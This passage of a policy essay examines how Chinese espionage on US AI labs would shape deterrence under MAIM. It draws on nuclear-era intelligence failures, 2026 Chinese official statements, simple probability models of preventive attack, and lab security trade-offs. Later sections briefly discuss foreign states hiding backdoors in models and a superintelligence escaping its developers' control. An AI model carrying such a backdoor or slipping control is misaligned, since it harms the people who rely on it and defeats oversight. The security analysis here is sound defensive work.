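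The calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts noted that this pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the possibility because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply them. In fact, the Soviets were already mining uranium in Eastern Europe and at sites in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

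Another accurate report may have made the estimate worse. In a 1948 memo, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA director said that the lack of progress in the summer of 1947 had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority. Stalin had reason to be unhappy, because Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947. But a project behind Kurchatov's schedule could still be years ahead of the American forecast.

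People with more access to secrets did not make better forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb. They tended to expect it later than less-informed people did, as Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, knew that the United States controlled nearly all the world's known uranium, and in November 1945 he told senators to expect a Soviet bomb in 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take about five. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

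Gordin does not think the physicists simply understood the problem better. Uranium supply and industrial capacity did slow the Soviets most, as Groves expected, but Groves underestimated how far Stalin could force a ruined economy to serve one project. Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", from knowing how to build one to owning a stockpile. Many kept predicting that the Soviet bomb was "five years" away as the years passed.

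Physical evidence confirmed the Soviet test. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on special filters. The detection system's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes. After more flights and laboratory tests, Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. Burr (2009), who published many of the documents, notes that CIA analysts had repeated the mid-1953 forecast on 20 September, more than three weeks after the test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials did not want to believe the news and needed further evidence.

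The CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but he was comparing the test with the earliest date in the forecast. The most probable date in the forecast was almost four years off.

### The missile gap

American analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet missiles, overestimating their number. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Analysts knew the rocket worked, but not how many the Soviets were deploying, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build. Some official forecasts predicted hundreds within a few years. American spy planes found no such force, but they had photographed too little of the country to rule it out. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

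The first successful American photographic satellite returned its film in August 1960. In June 1961, the official estimate was still that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better photographs and reports from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

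Satellites could settle this argument because a missile launcher is a large object that stays in one place. The nearest equivalent in AI is the number and size of data centres, but photographs could not settle a similar argument about how much of a lab's research its models do.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981, the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, although it was not planning one. Under Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, officers abroad had orders to watch for such things as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual blood drives.

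Soviet-bloc intelligence was well informed about the West. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. But Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described colleagues who reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, though they did not believe in the threat of an attack. Moscow then received a stream of reports that seemed to support its fears.

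In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack and how close the two sides came to war. Either way, the Soviet collection system was badly designed, because it rewarded officers for finding signs of danger but not for finding innocent explanations for them. A Chinese programme that asked every source for signs of American superintelligence could go wrong in the same way.

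### The surprise over DeepSeek

A more recent case involves AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. In AI Frontiers, Arnold quotes a Cipher Brief article's inference that US intelligence had done only initial research and had not warned of what DeepSeek had accomplished.

Much of the relevant information was public. In December 2024 DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report on its design and training. The report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still mistook the figure for the full cost of competing with American labs, and technology shares fell sharply a week after R1 came out.

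The evidence of an intelligence failure is thin, because officials may have ignored a classified warning or preferred not to mention it. But published discoveries are easy to overlook. In 1940 American scientists published a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet physicists recognised the paper's importance three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. China's large open-source intelligence system makes an important American paper less likely to go unread, but someone still has to realise which papers matter.

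### How often good access led to a wrong conclusion

The table sorts these cases by the quality of the access and of the conclusion, and adds two that went better. In 1964, the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks in advance, helped by photographs of the test site. It also established that Nazi Germany was far from a bomb, but only after invading troops had reached the German scientists and laboratories, as Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues point out in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a history of American atomic intelligence.

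| | Conclusion roughly right | Conclusion wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good access | Soviet view of the American bomb by mid-1945; German bomb after the invasion; Soviet missiles after satellites; China's 1964 test | Moscow's first reaction to the British report; Operation RYAN; DeepSeek |
| Poor access | None | German bomb before the invasion; Soviet bomb; missile gap |

The conclusion was wrong in three of the seven cases with good access and in all three cases with poor access. Counting differently would change these numbers. For example, the Soviet bomb could count as a case of good access because of Bitterfeld, and Stalin's surprise at Hiroshima could count as a separate failure. Good access helped most with questions about a physical object or a technical design, and less when leaders distrusted the source or had already decided what they expected to find.

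American analysts also erred in both directions, underestimating the Soviet bomb but overestimating German progress and Soviet missiles. During the war, Groves repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Jackson and colleagues consider this understandable, because a false alarm would have done little harm compared with missing a real German bomb. They contrast this with Iraq in 2003, when the United States invaded a country that posed no real threat. Under MAIM, a false alarm about AI could also start a conflict.

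A handful of famous cases is a biased sample, though. Suppose intelligence services make 100 estimates of this kind and get 80 right. If historians write about half of the 20 failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will hear of ten failures and four successes. They would put the failure rate at 71 per cent, when it is really 20 per cent. Services also keep many successes secret to protect their sources. These cases are therefore useful for learning how a well-informed state can go wrong, but not for estimating how often China would.

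### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme, while the frontier labs are companies that need customers and investors, so they publish test results and sell access to many of their models. Chinese engineers can try out a released model to see what it does, which Soviet scientists could not do with an American atomic bomb. China therefore starts with a much better idea of American capabilities than the Soviet Union had in 1943.

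The spies' motives also differed. Most of the atomic spies were communists who volunteered and did not want money, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally. China's ruling party has no comparable following among American engineers, so the Ministry of State Security would have to rely more on money, patriotism or pressure on relatives. But spies now face smaller risks. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who helped pass on Greenglass's information, and sentenced Greenglass to 15 years in prison. Linwei Ding received less than one year for stealing Google's trade secrets.

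The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but most of them built or ran factories and knew little about the weapon. A frontier AI lab has only a few thousand employees, and many of them use its best internal models every day. AI 2027's estimate that 0.5 per cent of staff are compromised is based on the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important people, so differences in motive and access between the two workforces also affect that estimate.

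Most of the difficulty of copying the bomb lay in building the factories. About two-thirds of American spending on the bomb went to construction, according to Ord, and the Soviets had to build a similar industry even though they had the design. AI software is much easier to copy, but running it takes chips, which play roughly the role uranium did. American analysts in the 1940s trusted too much in US control of uranium, and anyone who judges a rival's AI progress mainly by its chip supply could make the same mistake.

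A more serious limit on the comparison is that intelligence about AI goes out of date faster. Ord estimates that key ideas from the atomic programmes reached the Soviets between two months and two years after the breakthrough, and expects similar leaks from AI projects even if their security is as good as that of Los Alamos. A two-year-old bomb design was still extremely useful in the 1940s, but a report on an AI lab that old would be almost worthless for tracking. If China distrusted its intelligence for a year, as Beria did, it could miss the period in which it might respond.

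Automated research would leave no physical trace like the particles over the Pacific, but attempts to keep it secret can still reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov warned Stalin about a possible atomic bomb after noticing that British and American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Soviet readers later compared two editions of the official American report on the bomb project and found that the second had dropped a sentence about reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. They learned from the deletion that the problem was important. Chinese analysts can look for similar clues in the labs' system cards and redacted risk reports, including subjects that a lab has suddenly stopped discussing.

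## What Chinese leaders would conclude from knowing US capabilities

Chinese leaders have to judge both how capable American AI is and how that capability will affect China's security. Espionage helps much more with the first judgement. Soviet spies gave Moscow a detailed description of the atomic bomb, yet Hiroshima still seems to have shocked Stalin.

Suppose China's leaders see a 40 per cent chance that an American project has reached superintelligence. They also think that if it has, there is a 30 per cent chance that China will lose nearly all its power. Ignoring other threats to China, the overall chance is the product of the two:

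0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent.

A spy with complete access then confirms that the Americans have succeeded. The first number rises to 1, and the product becomes

1 × 0.3 = 30 per cent.

The leaders are now two and a half times as worried. Further proof that the Americans have superintelligence cannot raise their estimate above 30 per cent; only evidence about its consequences could.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, lists three doubts that help to explain such a figure. A rival may doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could stop its holder from getting its way. It may also doubt that the United States is on track to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Chinese leaders put the chances of these three things being true at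 50, 75 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is again 30 per cent.

Spies could help China judge whether the US is on track by finding out how large the American lead is and how fast it is growing. If they established that the lead was big enough, the figure would rise from 30 to 40 per cent. They could also report what American officials intend, though Patell and Guest point out that governments change and the prospect of dominance may change the people in them. Even if spies somehow settled both questions and both answers were bad for China, the figure would rise only to 50 per cent, because nobody in Washington knows either whether such an advantage is possible.

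### Delaney's three probabilities

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70 per cent. This means that the Communist Party loses control of the country or that China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months: 60 per cent.
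3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: 60 per cent.

The product, about 25 per cent, is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats and sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the chance of a war or the chance that American superintelligence would actually ruin China.

The result depends heavily on what China believes. If the probability that China expects disaster is 30 per cent instead of 70, the product falls to 11 per cent. If it is 100 per cent, the product rises only to 36 per cent. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent but notes that China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States will escalate.

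Delaney gives two main reasons China might expect to lose its power. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI systems do the research, and the United States could turn it into economic and then military dominance. American developers could also lose control of a superintelligence, which might then disempower both countries, so American promises of restraint would not protect China.

These are reasons to think the danger is real. Delaney relies partly on China's monitoring of US projects to argue that Chinese leaders would also believe it is. Monitoring supports the first judgement well, but it supports the second only if China can infer a technology's consequences from watching its development. Delaney's two counterpoints concern different parts of this argument.

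Chinese scepticism about language models mainly affects the first judgement, because someone can doubt that American methods will produce superintelligence and still think it would be decisive. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a prominent critic of relying on large language models, but in 2023 he proposed that China give general AI the priority it once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

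An engineer advising Beijing might doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence but think that superintelligence would be decisive if built. A general might expect the Americans to build it but trust China's nuclear weapons to protect the country.

| Adviser | Chance that the US project succeeds | Chance that success would disempower China | Overall chance now | Overall chance once success is certain |
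|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| General | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both are calm today, but a reliable report that the Americans had succeeded would alarm only the engineer. China's current lack of alarm is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to good intelligence. Its reaction would depend on whether its leaders doubt that the technology will work or that it would be dangerous.

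Delaney's other counterpoint, that the effects of an unprecedented technology are hard to predict, applies to the second judgement. Even American experts, who have no need to spy on American labs, disagree about those effects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, will not end nuclear deterrence. A state could not rehearse, under real conditions, a strike meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival could deploy decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that AGI would give a country little power to coerce a nuclear state such as China.

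Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop new weapons, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The disagreement may come partly from having different systems in mind, since superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

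Fearon's argument seems strong for the next few years, because much of it depends on physics, engineering and the time it takes to build things. It is less reassuring about a system whose abilities nobody can describe. Either way, China could steal an American lab's files, and everything else Americans have written about the consequences of superintelligence, without resolving the disagreement.

### Are Chinese analysts as alert as American ones?

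Some critics of MAIM, including Delaney in earlier work, doubted that powerful states would have the foresight to act against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many US national security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert.

That is a sensible starting assumption, because China has a large system for reading foreign publications and most of the arguments are on public websites. American leaders also speak openly about the stakes. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who reads these statements has some reason to think that Washington wants dominance and would use it.

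But alert Chinese analysts may still disagree, as American analysts do, with some expecting disaster and others trusting the nuclear deterrent. They also may not persuade their leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja offer no evidence about what Chinese analysts think.

### What Chinese officials have said and done

In the most recent official statement, on 26 September 2026, China's foreign ministry said after a summit in the United States that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general. The ministry's spokesperson still spoke of "artificial intelligence" and said only that China respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*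 (2026). The statement was a diplomatic courtesy and does not show that Beijing expects machines to surpass humans.

The summit's practical results are better evidence. The two governments agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China apparently sees some risks worth discussing with its main rival, but it could want such talks because it fears accidents, without believing that American AI threatens its survival.

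Earlier in September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in an article for the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. His ministry would do much of the spying on American labs, and its ministers rarely publish such articles. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

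The article suggests that the ministry follows restricted American models closely enough to single out two of them, although both were already publicly known. In it, Chen starts from something the models can already do and names the Chinese systems it threatens. The risks Martin describes include AI's effect on military operations, but not an American superintelligence that leaves China powerless.

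Chen put political security first. He warned that hostile forces could use generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), which translates part of the article, explains that such campaigns could threaten the Communist Party's leadership. The Party's fall is one of the two outcomes that Delaney counts as disempowerment. Cheap AI propaganda may therefore make Chinese leaders fear losing power long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

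The day after Chen's article, the internet regulator issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. Martin notes that the framework is guidance, not law, but it shows that Chinese officials take seriously the idea behind Delaney's second route to disempowerment, an AI system that its developers cannot control. Officials who applied this idea to American labs could see a danger in American AI even if they trusted American intentions.

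Chinese reactions to Mythos began earlier in the summer. On 4 August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared the Americans could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. In June, Chinese security companies and leading state universities were already building teams of AI agents and human specialists to counter AI-driven attacks, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). That report comes from a small news site, but if it is accurate, the response was to strengthen China's own capabilities rather than to stop the American ones.

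Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July and warned against creating "new historical injustices". Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets his attendance as a sign that AI has become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. The warning fits Beijing's public argument that rich countries should not keep AI to themselves. Chen repeated that argument in September, calling AI an "international public good".

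China's planning documents mostly treat AI as a means of growth. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for China to take the lead in applying AI in industry. According to Cowhig's summary, the government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan includes automated research and engineering, which worries Western writers on superintelligence, as one useful application among many.

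At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told officials to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance of artificial intelligence". Chen quotes this instruction and calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition". Such language describes a contest that China must not lose, but it does not specify the consequences of losing.

Chinese companies and researchers are more willing to talk about AGI and superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company is aiming for AGI. These ideas are therefore familiar in China's technology industry. But the executives may not be warning officials about an American superintelligence, and they have commercial reasons to talk up the technology.

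Military researchers have paid attention for longer. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, surpassed the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research quoted by Patell and Guest. They saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's. If that view is still common, Chinese analysts may attribute a lab's progress to the Pentagon even when the Pentagon has little control over the lab.

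### Public messages and private beliefs

Most of this evidence comes from public writing, which officials may shape to persuade their audience. Chen's article criticises American export controls and closed AI models, which supports China's case for open ones. As head of the security ministry, he also benefits if other officials believe AI creates many new security threats. His fear of Mythos may still be sincere, especially since Western governments have warned about the same kind of hacking.

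Stan's August report claims to describe private opinion, which would be more valuable. But officials who talk about their private fears shortly before a summit may want the other side to hear about those fears. Still, the report agrees with what Chen wrote a month later, so the anxiety about hacking is probably real and not only a negotiating position.

Chinese leaders have not publicly said that American superintelligence would end China's position as a great power. Outsiders can infer very little from that silence, because leaders who believed it might keep quiet to avoid looking weak, frightening their own public or warning Washington that they were considering sabotage. Suppose outsiders start with a 50 per cent estimate that the leaders believe it, and assume that leaders who do would stay silent 80 per cent of the time and leaders who don't, 95 per cent. The silence should then lower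 their estimate only to 46 per cent.

China's spending is more informative, because a government that expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence would probably spend heavily on getting there first or on stopping the rival. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is consistent with leaders who doubt the danger, but also with leaders who lack the chips to race or are secretly preparing sabotage.

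The evidence from 2026 therefore indicates that Chinese leaders take American AI seriously as a hacking threat, a risk to political stability and a source of economic competition. Whether they expect it to leave China powerless is unknown. Delaney's 70 per cent looks high as a description of what they believe now, but is easier to defend as a forecast. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI has more visible effects, and Chen's article is an example of this. But Delaney concedes that China's establishment may find speculation about a decisive advantage hard to accept.

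Intelligence services can also bias what leaders believe. If the leadership orders the ministry to find signs that American AI threatens China's survival, its officers have an incentive to supply them, as Soviet officers did in Operation RYAN.

### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

A preventive attack is an attempt to stop a rival before it becomes more powerful. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to one. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a country would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

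This is a problem for MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks. If Burdette and Demelash are right and the United States gets AGI first, an American attack on China's AI projects would be more likely than a Chinese attack on American ones. Their finding does not directly contradict Delaney's 60 per cent estimate for Chinese sabotage, because that estimate assumes that China already expects disaster and includes cyberattacks well short of war.

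A later RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches similar conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables it uses:

- The expected shift in power. Pressure is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is fast and the first country keeps its lead.
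- The effectiveness of an attack. Leaders have less reason to strike if the rival can soon rebuild.
- The cost of an attack, including retaliation.
- How inevitable conflict seems. Leaders are more likely to act if they expect the stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands.

Some simple algebra shows how these beliefs interact with espionage. Let q be the chance that an American project will reach superintelligence if China leaves it alone, and d the chance that this would disempower China. Let e be the chance that sabotage would prevent it. Call the loss from disempowerment L and the expected cost of American retaliation C. Sabotage is worthwhile for China only if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost:

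q × d × e × L > C, or q × d > C / (e × L).

If retaliation would be a quarter as bad for China as disempowerment and sabotage has an even chance of working, then q × d has to exceed 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 per cent.

| Leaders' view of d | With poor intelligence, q = 60% | With excellent intelligence, q = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18%: no attack | 30%: no attack |
| 70% | 42%: no attack | 70%: attack |

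Better intelligence changes the decision only for leaders who already think that superintelligence would probably disempower China. If the chance of successful sabotage fell to a quarter, the threshold would rise to 100 per cent and even those leaders would hold back. The numbers are invented, and real governments do not decide on war with a formula, but the example shows why good Chinese espionage might calm a crisis or start one, depending on what leaders believe superintelligence would do to China.

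This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument in the 2025 collection that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. She thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities. That is plausible if uncertainty frightens the leaders, but in the second row of the table it holds them back.

Chinese leaders might attack even if they judged the consequences correctly. If Fearon is right, accurate beliefs would reassure them, because they could rely on their nuclear weapons even if the United States had AGI. But if American superintelligence would end China's power, leaders who knew this would be under the greatest pressure to attack. MAIM's supporters want the United States to anticipate that pressure and avoid racing ahead.

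If Chinese leaders overestimated the consequences, they might attack to prevent something that was never going to happen. Karl Mueller of RAND, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, but fear of one could still provoke an attack. The tendency to see American companies as arms of the state would add to this fear, as would American talk of winning everything. Clark points out that leaders who fully believe in powerful AI may be more likely to start a conflict over it than leaders who have never thought about it.

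Leaders who underestimated the consequences of advanced AI would have little reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. This lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. In Mueller's account, Chinese leaders might deliberately let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy the results, expecting China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private lab. Sabotage would then be counterproductive because it would damage the research China hoped to steal.

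Underestimation may not last, because a demonstration can change leaders' minds faster than reports do. Stalin gave his atomic project full priority only after Hiroshima. Mythos made the threat of AI hacking concrete enough for China's security minister to write about it. A comparable demonstration in weapons research could quickly raise d, the chance that leaders assign to disempowerment. If Chinese leaders changed their minds about superintelligence only after such a demonstration, they would have little time to check the intelligence or negotiate before deciding whether to attack.

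## What weak security implies for US policy

American labs probably cannot stop China from learning roughly how advanced their AI is, at least over the next year or two. A US strategy that works only if Beijing doesn't notice their progress is therefore likely to fail. How much the United States should spend on closing security gaps is less clear. It depends on how much of its lead the country loses through leaks, and on whether China is more dangerous when it knows more about US progress.

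### What leaks do to the American lead

The value of a stolen insight depends largely on what the thief can build with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful. Stealing the method before it was published would not have given a rival a working model, but the rival could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards. A thief without the chips, data or engineers to use an insight could still sell it to someone who had them.

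Their growth figures allow a rough estimate of what such theft is worth. Better algorithms triple the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, and developers also increase the computing power they use to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together that is a fifteenfold gain. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of its American rival's computing power, roughly the shortfall that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. If it knows every American method, it is where the American lab was

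ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years ago, or about 10 months.

If the Chinese lab's methods are also a year out of date, it is 30 times behind instead of ten, and the lag is ln 30 / ln 15 years, or about 15 months. In this example, stealing the methods saves the lab five months, and the chip shortage accounts for the other ten.

The estimate assumes smooth growth and treats algorithms and chips as interchangeable, although they are only partly so. It still shows why US chip export controls can protect part of the lead even when insights leak. The controls protect less of it when model weights leak, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

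### Why a short lag does not prove espionage

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best models on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

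Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

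All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. A comparison of the labs themselves would add the time the American lab uses a model internally before releasing it, and subtract the same delay for the Chinese lab. If the American lab's delay is three months and the Chinese lab's is one, a public lag of three months means the labs themselves are five months apart.

Successful espionage could produce a short lag, but so could published papers, distillation and good Chinese research. In Raschka's list, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model, was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out, presumably without the help of espionage. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. An American company with legal access to American chips and engineers can therefore trail the frontier by more than a Chinese one.

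The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how easily people read too much into gaps between model releases. Chinese labs released no flagship models for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and some observers took this as proof that the labs had depended on distillation. 佘 treats the later release of K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, although Moonshot could have trained it partly on answers collected before the defences were strengthened.

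The lag does not rule out espionage either. The investor Marc Andreessen has said he assumes China downloads all American AI research and code every night. Even if he were right, a shortage of chips could keep Chinese models months behind.

### The case for locking down

Andreessen's remark appears in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that makes the best-known case for much stricter security. He most fears that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models begin to accelerate progress. China could immediately use copies of the model for its own research, and the American lead would vanish. He argues that a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but that a lead of one to two months gives none.

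Aschenbrenner also thinks algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas export controls perhaps triple what Chinese labs pay for computing. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a tenfold advantage takes just over two years of perfect secrecy to build, and a hundredfold advantage takes more than four. Rivals often catch up with a new idea sooner than that, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. His higher figures therefore depend on a breakthrough that is unusually large and hard to rediscover. He expected one because he thought labs would soon run out of text to train on and need a new approach.

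He predicted in 2024 that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and the public record neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

The usual objection to strict security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that the country is better off keeping a lead that grows at 90 per cent of the old speed than losing all of it to theft. That depends on how fast China would move without the leaks, because strict security increases the lead only if it slows Chinese research more than American research. Suppose that, with leaks, American research moves at a speed of 100 and Chinese research at 95. Security that lowers the American speed to 90 and the Chinese speed to 70 widens the difference from 5 to 20. If Chinese research would still reach 90, because most ideas spread through papers and products, the same measures reduce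 the difference to zero.

This calculation leaves out sabotage, which is a reason for security even where secrets are worth little. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's work on model weights, wants to protect AI systems from malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft. Nevo argues that companies will not buy enough protection themselves. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. And if a company spent heavily on security while its competitors did not, it would fall behind them.

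IAPS's *AI Integrity* likewise argues that secret changes to a model get too little attention compared with theft. An army or a power company that relied on a model altered this way could lose far more than the developer.

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government programme led by the White House. It would fund secure chips and software, help labs screen staff, and have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses. It would start with small pilot facilities, followed by government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The programme aims to have the tools ready without requiring labs to use them immediately, so it would not by itself slow AI development. In August 2026, RAND concluded that builders could already use proven technology to construct SL5 data centres for running finished models, which makes the early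 part of Nevo's plan look more practical.

### The case for leaving China a view

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, want the superpowers' projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". In their view, a race behind heavy defences would invite panic, because each side would have to guess how far along the other was. If a state hardened its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation, they would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions.

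Delaney advises readers who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue SL5, because weaker security lets rivals see more and makes cyberattacks work better. If China can stop an American project by hacking, it has less reason to use missiles. Delaney also suggests that these readers build data centres far from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Readers who prefer that the United States race should instead harden data centres, prepare to spread training across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

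If a lab leaves security gaps that let a spy see its progress, it also exposes its secrets. A hacker who can read staff messages about the latest test results can usually read messages about how the staff achieved them. The same access may also help the hacker plan sabotage. Other intruders could use the same gaps, and Aschenbrenner names Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that MAIM's creators also want to stop AI capabilities from spreading uncontrollably, for example to terrorists. To prevent that while still letting China see its progress, a lab would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but not Chinese intelligence. That is conceivable at around SL3 on RAND's scale, but AI is steadily giving weaker attackers abilities that only states used to have.

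Even when news of their work leaks, labs can protect weights more easily than insights, because limits on outgoing data stop a two-terabyte file of weights but not a sentence describing an insight. That leaves three realistic situations.

| Security at US labs | What China can do | Effect on the US lead | Likely pressure on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | Track projects and copy models | Stays small | Little reason to attack, because it can follow quickly |
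| Strong for weights, weak for news | Track projects but not copy models directly | Can grow in plain view | Alarm, based on fairly good information |
| Strong for both | Neither | Can grow unseen | Guesswork, with a risk of attacking too early or too late |

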